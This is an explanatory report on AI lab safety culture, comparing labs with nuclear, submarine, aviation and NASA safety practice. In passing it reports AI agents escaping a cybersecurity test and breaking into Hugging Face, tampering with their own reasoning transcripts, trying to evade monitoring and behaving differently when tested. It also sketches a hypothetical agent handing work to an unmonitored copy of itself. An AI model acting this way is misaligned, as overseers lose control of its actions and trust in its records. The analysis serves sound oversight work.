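# Whether frontier AI labs can build a safety culture, and how that differs from employing alignment researchers

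## What a safety culture is and how it differs from a safety team

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ alignment researchers, who do technical work to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Safety culture is broader. It consists of the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in everyday work, including when safety conflicts with other goals. The term comes from the nuclear industry and has only recently been applied to AI companies.

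People borrowed the idea of a safety culture because a company can mishandle a danger that its own staff understand. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists organisational risk as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, racing between competitors and AI systems that escape human control. It says a lab might leak a model by accident or suppress its own employees' concerns. In the summer of 2026, models escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, and several lab employees resigned to warn the public. One of the most senior, David Robinson of OpenAI, called the company's culture broken in an essay for The Atlantic and defended the charge in a radio interview (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try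 to make good choices" (excerpted in Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*), but he thought the company was still taking less care than necessary.

Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 launches, according to passages of his essay that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a lab's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Before a release, a lab's staff also run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack, or misbehaves in ways its developers did not intend. The lab publishes the results in a system card, which also describes the new model's abilities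 and known faults. After his work on these documents, Robinson concluded, "We need to talk about culture."

### The nuclear definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in INSAG-1, its 1986 summary report on the Chernobyl accident. The report left the term's meaning open, but its use spread. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, then defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

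INSAG used "overriding" to mean that safety should come first when it conflicts with production targets or project schedules. "Warranted by their significance" means that the attention should be proportionate, so a trivial fault need not stop the plant. INSAG divided safety culture into a framework, which managers must provide, and the response of staff at every level who work within it. It considered good procedures insufficient if people follow them mechanically. It also expected large organisations to keep independent internal units that scrutinise safety practice and report to senior management, so it did not intend attitudes to replace specialists. A safety team is therefore one part of a safety culture, and INSAG's account does not justify dissolving a lab's team in the name of culture.

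A later guide, the IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), added that most people must acknowledge a core of these attitudes and that the attitudes must change slowly. It also described three stages of development. In the first, an organisation treats safety as a set of rules that outsiders impose. In the second, it adopts good safety performance as a goal of its own, and in the third, it assumes that its performance can always improve. An organisation can show traits of all three stages at once.

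In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter that remains a standard account of the subject, the psychologist James Reason (1997) called the INSAG definition "something of a 'motherhood' statement", an ideal nobody could disagree with, but without the means of reaching it. INSAG had predicted that every organisation would read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions that are harder to answer with a slogan. Examples are whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety, and whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available.

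The term "safety culture" comes from INSAG-1, which blamed Chernobyl mainly on the operators' actions. INSAG's revised account of 1992 put the main blame on the reactor's design instead. This history is a reason for caution, because culture is a tempting explanation even for accidents that also have a large technical cause.

### What a lab publishes and what it assumes

A lab's culture is hard to judge from outside. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein described this difficulty in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), where he distinguished three levels at which a culture shows itself.

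Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see or hear, such as buildings, organisation charts, rituals and published documents, including system cards. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein pointed out that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids but meant quite different things by them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outsiders should inspect AI companies, applies the same caution to labs. It says auditors should check not only that safety policies exist but also whether the company actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. Companies' written safety frameworks also say little about culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and 8 of them got 10% or less on risk culture.

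Stated values are what members of an organisation say they believe. Responding to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (quoted in People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). Such a statement may describe real conduct or only an aspiration. Schein's example of a gap between stated values and conduct is Hewlett-Packard. Its celebrated "HP Way" promised teamwork, but engineers in its computer division learned that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

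Underlying assumptions are beliefs that people no longer notice they hold, and Schein considers them the essence of a culture. They begin as a leader's proposals, which others can question as mere opinion. If a proposal works repeatedly, the group forgets that it was ever a proposal and begins to regard anyone who doubts it as a foreigner or as crazy. In an earlier MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, Schein added that a group teaches these assumptions to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. This is why a culture, including its bad habits, can outlast its founders.

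OpenAI's "iterative deployment" fits this pattern closely. It means releasing systems early and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Robinson told WBOI that this worked well for chatbots, but that agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world, demand far more rigour and redundancy. If he is right, the company's past success taught it to rely on an approach that is no longer adequate. The reactions that Mowshowitz collected were divided. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to spread the idea, while an OpenAI employee who writes as roon called it a massive success and argued that if further scaling has become too dangerous, iterative deployment is how everyone found out. This public disagreement is a mildly hopeful sign, because it shows that people are aware of the assumption. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI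 safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a shift in the company's thinking but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

### Four working parts

Schein's levels help people interpret a culture, but they have little empirical support. Reason's account is closer to a list of components, and research on safety management supports it better. Reason sided with those who think a culture is something an organisation has, and can change by changing its practices, against those who think it is what the organisation is. He argued, following the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, that adults rarely change their values to fit an organisation's plan, but that managers can change how people report, review and decide.

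Reason named four parts of a safety culture. In a reporting culture, people disclose their own errors and near-misses. For example, an engineer at an AI lab discovers that she left a test environment connected to the internet overnight, and she reports it although nothing happened. She will do that only in a just culture, where everyone knows which conduct is punished. The lab thanks her, but it disciplines a colleague who deliberately switched off the monitoring to save time. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty, which staff would find neither credible nor fair. In a flexible culture, control passes to whoever understands the hazard and returns afterwards. If an agent misbehaves in a test at midnight, the engineer on duty shuts it down without waiting for a vice-president.

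The last part is a learning culture, which draws the right conclusions from all this information and carries out the reforms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some AI companies recently revised their safety frameworks when earlier risk thresholds had been crossed. Such a revision counts as learning in Reason's sense if the company made it because it now understands the risk better, but not if it changed the threshold because its model had already crossed it.

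Together the four parts produce what Reason called an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of what could make it fail. His ideal, which he admitted is hard to achieve, would keep an organisation moving towards safety "regardless of the leadership's personality or current commercial concerns". As evidence that the effort is worthwhile, he noted that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Reason credited most of the gap to safety culture, but he inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not measure any airline's culture. Airlines also differ in wealth and in the countries that supervise them, so the gap shows how large the effect of organisational causes could be, not how large it is.

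### Culture and climate

Researchers cannot measure assumptions directly, so they usually hand out questionnaires. A questionnaire captures safety climate, which is what employees say about safety priorities at one moment. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a survey for hospital staff, cautions that surveys of perceptions generally cannot measure the rest of a culture, such as behaviour, values and competencies. But *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* finds that much of the literature uses "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, and it reports more than 51 definitions of safety culture.

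The difference matters in practice for a lab. Washburn, of the Campbell Institute at the US National Safety Council, explains that climate can look good while operations run smoothly and change once they fall behind. Staff surveyed in a quiet month may sincerely say that the company would delay a launch for safety, but their confidence isn't tested until the week before a launch.

### What researchers produce and what they do not decide

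Alignment researchers produce findings (such as that a model conceals its mistakes under certain conditions), techniques for training or monitoring models, and evaluations that other people can run. They usually do not decide whether or when a model is released, or how much computing power each project gets. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of future, far more capable systems. The team got about 1–2%, according to New Yorker reporting summarised by Tech Brew. Jan Leike led alignment at the company but did not control its priorities, and he resigned in 2024, saying that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

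The *Singapore Consensus* observes that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its own system, the resulting risk depends largely on the company's processes for responding. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment and good test results are properties of one component, the model, and that they are necessary but do not establish safety, because accidents also arise from the way sound components, people and incentives interact. INSAG made a similar point about nuclear research in 1991 when it asked how promptly results reach the designers and what appeal route exists if the first person a researcher notifies does nothing.

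A lab with a strong safety culture still needs alignment research. Robinson himself called alignment a science problem that more resources and effort will not solve because "we don't know how". Mowshowitz thinks that even the safety culture Robinson wants, one as strong as an airport's, would be insufficient for systems more intelligent than people. He has a point, because a lab with exemplary habits but no means of detecting deception in its models could be deceived by them without knowing it.

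A count of safety staff cannot establish whether a lab has a safety culture. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figure too low but didn't offer another. Anthropic also said that safety was "not siloed into one function", a claim about culture that a head count cannot test. How people outside the safety team behave would be better evidence. Mowshowitz offers one observer's impression of this, based on his own conversations. He finds a greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than elsewhere, but also finds that many people there expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals.

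### Four tests of a durable culture

The table compares a lab that relies on good researchers alone with one whose safety culture works.

| | Good researchers only | Working safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the knowledge | The specialists who did the work | The specialists, and the engineers and managers who must act on it |
| What happens when that person leaves | The knowledge and the influence leave too | Successors inherit the practice, and colleagues expect them to keep it |
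| Who is bound | The safety team | Everyone whose work can create the hazard |
| What happens under deadline pressure | The researcher must argue for a delay | The launch team must justify going ahead |

Four tests follow from the comparison:

1. The culture survives departures, including those of the people who built it.
2. It binds people outside the safety team, from infrastructure engineers to the chief executive.
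3. It holds when it is costly, for instance when a delay lets a competitor release first.
4. It catches problems nobody was assigned, because people other than the specialists know what danger looks like and speak up about it.

These criteria are this report's own. The first and third draw on Reason's ideal, and the second and fourth draw on INSAG's insistence on involving staff at every level, but neither Reason nor INSAG proposed them as a set.

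### A flaw two days before a launch

Suppose a lab plans to release a coding agent on Thursday. On Tuesday, a researcher finds that in 6 of 200 test runs the agent handed part of its work to a second copy of itself, and the monitoring software recorded nothing the copy did. She cannot yet tell whether this is harmless.

Suppose a researcher at a lab with good researchers but no safety culture finds a flaw in an agent's monitoring two days before launch. She writes a clear note to her manager, who agrees that it looks bad and forwards it to the head of the launch. He asks whether she can show that the flaw would hurt anyone, which she can't do in two days. The evaluations required by the safety framework are complete and the system card is final. No rule covers a finding that arrives this late, and the only executive who has ever stopped a launch is on holiday. The agent launches on Thursday,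 with a note to repair the monitoring in the next version. Nobody has lied or broken a rule. If nothing goes wrong, people will remember that this launch turned out fine when the next late finding arrives. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed from it yet.

In a lab with a working safety culture, the same researcher's finding is handled differently. A week earlier, an infrastructure engineer with no safety duties noticed a gap in the logs and reported it, and the colleague who reviews such reports connects it with the new finding. The researcher doesn't have to prove harm, because the standing rule is that a launch with a gap in its monitoring waits until someone shows the gap is harmless. The engineer on duty has stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, a test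 or a release, and he uses it. The launch slips by nine days and a competitor releases first.

Suppose the flaw then proves harmless. The managers still thank both reporters in front of the whole company, because people who see someone punished for a false alarm will keep their next concern to themselves. The evaluation team adds delegated copies to its standard tests. The researcher later takes another job, and her successor runs the test before every release.

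The first lab might also have postponed the launch, perhaps because the researcher knew the chief executive and called him at home on Tuesday night. An outsider would then see the same delay and the same repair at both labs. But the first lab's delay would have depended on a personal connection that the next researcher to find a flaw may not have.

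## What other dangerous industries show about building one

Several industries have tried to make safety depend less on the right person noticing a problem. The best-documented attempts come from the US Navy's submarine force, commercial aviation and American nuclear power. Each attempt followed accidents and started with rules, records, training or inspections, which reformers expected would lead to changes in attitudes.

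### Submarines after the Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank on a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's reconstruction, as presented to Congress. A silver-brazed pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Seawater short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. The shipyard had been warned about the joints during the last overhaul, when inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of the roughly 3,000 on board, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Of those, 14% were substandard, a rate that implies more than 400 bad joints across the submarine.

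Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow programme. It covers the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. Before a submarine may operate without restrictions, the Navy must certify its design, materials, fabrication and testing. Certification requires signed records, such as weld forms and pressure-test results. If they are incomplete, the Navy cannot certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

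Three separate parts of the Navy's headquarters enforce the rules. Programme managers oversee cost and schedule, technical authorities set the standards and decide on exceptions, and a safety office audits everyone, including contractors and headquarters itself. So a manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement alone. Before approving a submarine for sea trials, the responsible official must discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions. Once a year, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

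Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and only one after SUBSAFE began. This record is impressive, but the earlier losses include primitive boats, and submarine design improved for many reasons after 1963. Sullivan was also responsible for the technical requirements of the programme he was describing.

The one later loss was USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. Kroll and colleagues say SUBSAFE covered it, while NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, says Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank for unknown reasons. *Submiss* (Bradley, 1999), an article reprinted in the Congressional Record, helps reconcile the two accounts. The Navy meant to bring Scorpion's fleet up to the new standard but had postponed much of the work. A memorandum written weeks before the sinking put full certification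 off until 1974.

In 1967 the Navy used Scorpion to try out a shorter overhaul that would keep submarines at sea for more of the time. It cost $3.2 million, while a standard overhaul cost over $20 million and took almost two years. Scorpion then sailed under a depth limit and without a working emergency system for blowing out its ballast tanks. A Court of Inquiry decided that the missing safety work had nothing to do with the loss, and Sullivan likewise told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it. They could hardly be sure of this if the cause is unknown. The Navy's claim that it has never lost a certified submarine is accurate, but it leaves out the decision to send an uncertified one to sea because certification took too long. The young programme did badly on the third test, whether a culture holds when safety takes time and money. Bradley writes that the Navy quietly dropped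 the shorter overhauls afterwards.

### Confidential reports and junior pilots

Aviation's problem in the 1970s was that knowledge of a hazard stayed within the airline that discovered it. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

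The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting such errors in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the next year. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA waives its penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. This arrangement puts Reason's just culture into written rules. It has produced well over a million reports, although nobody can calculate from voluntary reports how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

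A second reform addressed warnings inside the cockpit. In December 1978, the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear fault. His crew mentioned that fuel was running low but did not press the point, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. United began training in what became known as crew resource management, which teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to state a concern plainly and repeat it. The FAA later made the training compulsory for airlines.

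*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 accounts of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer because accidents were too rare to show a difference. Kroll and colleagues add that a junior pilot's override holds only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe, a condition that training cannot supply. If an airline praises assertiveness but penalises the resulting delays, its co-pilots will soon stop speaking up.

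### Inspection by rivals

The American nuclear industry also failed to share a warning effectively. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio recovered after a relief valve stuck open. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

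The electricity companies responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to observe a plant in operation and grade it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn one another's results, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. According to Joseph Rees's history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the companies founded INPO because every one of them believed after Three Mile Island that another accident anywhere could finish the whole industry.

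Embarrassment did not always get plants to improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did not act. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. Peer inspection worked at Peach Bottom only after a regulator with the power to shut the plant down had intervened.

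Emergency shutdowns fell steeply across the industry over the next two decades. The regulator was also tightening its rules and companies were replacing equipment, so INPO was not solely responsible for the drop. More than 20 years of inspections did not prevent damage to the reactor at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

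### Whether accidents are inevitable

Davis-Besse is consistent with the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a catastrophe however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that this creates a dilemma for managers, because giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while central control does the reverse.

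Partly in reply, a group of researchers around Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to defy Perrow's prediction, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the operators of power grids. They called them high-reliability organisations because they run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the five principles that came out of this research:

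1. **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff study every near miss and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
2. **Reluctance to simplify.** People with different training offer competing explanations of an odd event, and reviewers regularly try to find fault with the accepted one.
3. **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the system is doing and checks whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.
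4. **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise for surprises, including ones for which no procedure exists.
5. **Under-specification of structures.** Authority moves to whoever has the relevant expertise, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

The researchers replied to Perrow that culture lets an organisation be centralised and decentralised at once, because when everyone shares the same priorities, managers can trust people on the spot to act alone. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a later attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by applying each to a different period in an organisation's life. High-reliability theory describes the years when the practices work. Practice then slowly departs from procedure as people find quicker ways to do their jobs. Perrow's theory applies once an emergency suddenly demands close coordination that the organisation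 can no longer provide.

The compromise is sensible, but it makes high-reliability theory hard to refute, because supporters can always say that an organisation that had a disaster had already stopped being highly reliable. The original studies also selected organisations for their good records. They show what safe organisations do, but careless but lucky organisations might do some of the same things. Dietterich nevertheless concluded that nobody should deploy AI in high-risk work where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability.

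### How NASA lost the same lesson twice

NASA is the best-known example of such decay. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

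In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the disaster to a gradual acceptance of risk rather than to managers knowingly gambling with lives, the popular explanation. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier shuttle flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and approved another flight, and that judgement became the standard for the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. When engineers opposed the launch in January 1986, they had to argue against their own earlier findings without the kind of data NASA's rules required. Kroll and colleagues take the case to show that permission to dissent is not enough without protected channels and a real ability to affect the decision.

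After the Challenger accident, NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years, redesigned the boosters and created a new safety office. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the missions for which it had pictures, and that NASA had come to regard this as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

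Congress then turned to the Navy for a model. It heard about SUBSAFE from Sullivan and about the Navy's reactor programme from Bowman, in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*. Sullivan admitted that SUBSAFE had decayed too. Reviewers in the mid-1980s found that past success had encouraged complacency and that people had begun to treat standards as goals. But the Navy had a way to notice this drift before it killed anyone. It ordered the first evaluation in 1984, before Challenger and without having lost another submarine, and the independent audit office it set up the next year found further problems. NASA's safety staff, by contrast, depended for money and influence on the programmes they were supposed to check.

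These histories share a weakness. Investigators of a disaster look for ignored warnings and usually find them, but few people look for warnings that other organisations ignored without consequence.

### What the statistics show

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of culture across many workplaces, mostly with surveys of safety climate. Beus and colleagues (2010) pooled such studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries* and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's climate and its later injuries. Workplaces with better scores had somewhat fewer injuries, and climate accounted for roughly 6% of the variation. Injuries predicted a poor climate slightly better than a poor climate predicted injuries, with a correlation of about −0.29, presumably because people who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's priorities.

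An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006), *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance*, is a little more encouraging. It found a link between safety climate and accidents that was weak overall and consistent only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards. So climate seems to have some value in predicting accidents. That is well short of showing that improving a company's climate would reduce its accidents, since good managers may produce both a better climate and fewer accidents.

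Experiments would answer this question better, but there are few good ones. One of the clearest is in Zohar's *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002). Researchers regularly asked workers how often their supervisor had talked to them about safety and gave each supervisor the results every week. Supervisors raised safety more often, minor injuries fell and more workers wore their earplugs, while the comparison groups did not change. The intervention was cheap, and it worked by changing what supervisors did rather than asking anyone to adopt new values.

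Reviews of the wider literature are less definite. Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy*, found that 29 of 33 hospital studies reported some improvement in safety culture or patient outcomes. But most only compared a hospital before and after the change, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed formal workplace safety management systems. The results were mostly favourable, but the reviewers found too little good evidence to recommend for or against these systems.

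The findings are also hard to apply to catastrophes because the studies mostly count common injuries such as cuts and falls, which a company can prevent while neglecting rarer dangers. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its low injury rate for evidence that its processes were safe. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it judged its control of dangerous agents by how rarely its chatbot gives offensive answers.

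### Robinson's case for borrowing from these industries

David Robinson wants AI labs to learn directly from these industries. His essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, criticised OpenAI's iterative deployment. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that this approach effectively guarantees failures, and cited as an example the intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. He called for "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted by Drudge Retort), because the harm from each failure grows as models become more capable. He argued that labs have far less redundancy than a nuclear plant, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single meltdown.

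In an NPR interview republished by WBOI, Robinson gave the example of an airport mechanic who sleeps badly and ticks the wrong box, but whose passengers are still safe because other checks will catch the mistake. He thinks AI labs lack such checks and the people who know how to design them, though he wrote that people outside AI companies do know how. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an account of his essay in the Israeli newspaper Globes, he wrote that in more than three years at OpenAI he had, to the best of his knowledge, met no colleague with professional experience in keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or preventing financial collapses. He acknowledged that the need was fairly new, because even six months earlier the models had been much less dangerous.

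That last quotation comes from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, which also gives OpenAI's reply. The company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI could also point to its decision that same week to shelve the launch of a model called Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests. A cancelled launch is better evidence than a statement, because it costs money. But one cancellation does not show whether the next would depend on the same few executives.

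OpenAI defends iterative deployment more fully in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025). Mowshowitz praised the document's clarity in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* but disagreed with several of its assumptions. OpenAI once expected one sudden leap to human-level AI and now expects a series of gradually stronger systems. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and the public has time to adapt. Real users also find faults that a company's own testers would never think of.

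The older industries give this argument some support. None of them came close to perfection the first time. The Navy created SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank, and changed its certification criterion 37 times over the next 11 years. But Williams and Yampolskiy list only "a limited degree of trial-and-error learning" among the traits of high-reliability organisations, which prefer to learn from near misses and simulations. The Navy also still had its other submarines after Thresher sank, and could immediately restrict how deep they went. Robinson's worst case is a failure that allows no second attempt. OpenAI's approach is the normal way to learn if failures stay small enough to recover from. If one of them might not, OpenAI needs a reason to expect a smaller warning first, and gradual progress in abilities does not guarantee that.

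### What does not transfer easily

In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, says he thinks a safety culture is essential but expects it to be hard to build, because people in AI disagree about which risks matter most, have no standard safety practices and would have to change established habits. A nuclear engineer and her manager both know that the core must not melt, but two people at an AI lab may disagree about whether the main danger is a biased answer, a cyberattack or a model that resists shutdown, and each may regard the other's concern as a distraction.

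The hazards of AI also change faster than those of submarines. Water pressure at a given depth is the same as it was in 1963, so the Navy can keep refining one set of requirements. Robinson said in the NPR interview that AI now needs much more rigour than it did "even a few months ago". A lab that copied SUBSAFE's way of writing manuals too literally might certify a new model against the dangers known a year earlier.

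Labs have a short accident history too, although it is growing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts by models to evade monitoring. If the figure is roughly right, the labs have plenty of near misses to learn from. DVIDS, a US military news service, quotes Sullivan telling an audience that people have to examine near misses in detail. In aviation, near misses are much more useful because rival companies can read about them.

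A harder problem is that engineers have no settled standard for a safe model. An inspector could compare an ultrasonic reading of a Thresher joint with a specification. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports Robinson's complaint that the AI industry has not even defined alignment, so it is unclear what a signed certificate of alignment would certify. He also warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and might behave differently once in use. Careful paperwork cannot fix that problem, which inspectors of pipe joints do not face.

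Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how new AI systems are and how hard they are to assess, and that established safety methods still work for them. They also reject the focus on hypothetical future disasters. Their argument is persuasive for much of a lab's daily work. A lab could already demand SUBSAFE-style signed evidence on ordinary engineering questions, such as whether a test environment has an internet connection, whether the monitoring is switched on and who may approve a release. The argument is weaker for a model that might deceive its testers, since the older methods assume that a component behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected.

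They are more cautious about culture itself and, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn that engineers tend to treat it as something an organisation can install, like an operating system. This complicates Robinson's proposal to bring in experts from other fields. A lab could appoint a nuclear industry veteran as chief sceptic, but experiments on group decisions have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues regard the criticism as a formality. Without independence, information or influence, she would provide only the appearance of scrutiny. In Kroll and colleagues' view, the organisation needs to agree beforehand that a concern like hers will be decisive, so that she does not have to win the same argument before every launch.

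## How labs take up safety research, and what they leave

Alignment research makes models safer only if a lab uses the results routinely. A new method usually has to pass through six steps first, and a good one can fail at any of them. Researchers publish it, or at least circulate it inside the lab. Someone on a team that builds or releases models agrees to sponsor it, and engineers try it on a real model. Managers decide whether it is worth the resources it needs. The lab then makes it a default part of training or release, and someone keeps it working as the models change.

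### From a paper to routine practice

Outsiders can see the research that labs publish, but labs don't publish everything. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, writes that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. An unpublished method can still protect the lab's own models, but other labs cannot copy it.

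Publishing a method doesn't by itself change how a lab trains its models, so the method needs a sponsor inside the lab. Finding one is hardest for outside researchers, who don't attend the meetings where a lab plans its next model. Buck Shlegeris (2021) described a way around this in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*. Redwood, the non-profit where he was chief technology officer, would try methods on a small scale, so that a lab could get help from people who had already made them work.

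Many promising ideas fail when tested on real models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers learned to match combinations of artificial neurons to concepts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024–25 the methods that had worked on simplified models were failing on real ones, and for practical tasks such as lie detection they generally did no better than simpler techniques. A lab that left these methods out of its release process at that point was making a reasonable engineering decision.

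A method that passes its trial may still take up computing power or staff time, or annoy customers with false alarms. The team that ships the product bears these burdens, while the benefit may be only that an accident doesn't happen. Managers can reject the method at this stage without anyone disputing the research.

Even an inexpensive safeguard helps only if a lab uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitoring the company now uses on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time. OpenAI may be too confident about what the monitoring would have caught, because the agents had looked into ways of editing their own transcripts, and outside investigators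 found small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

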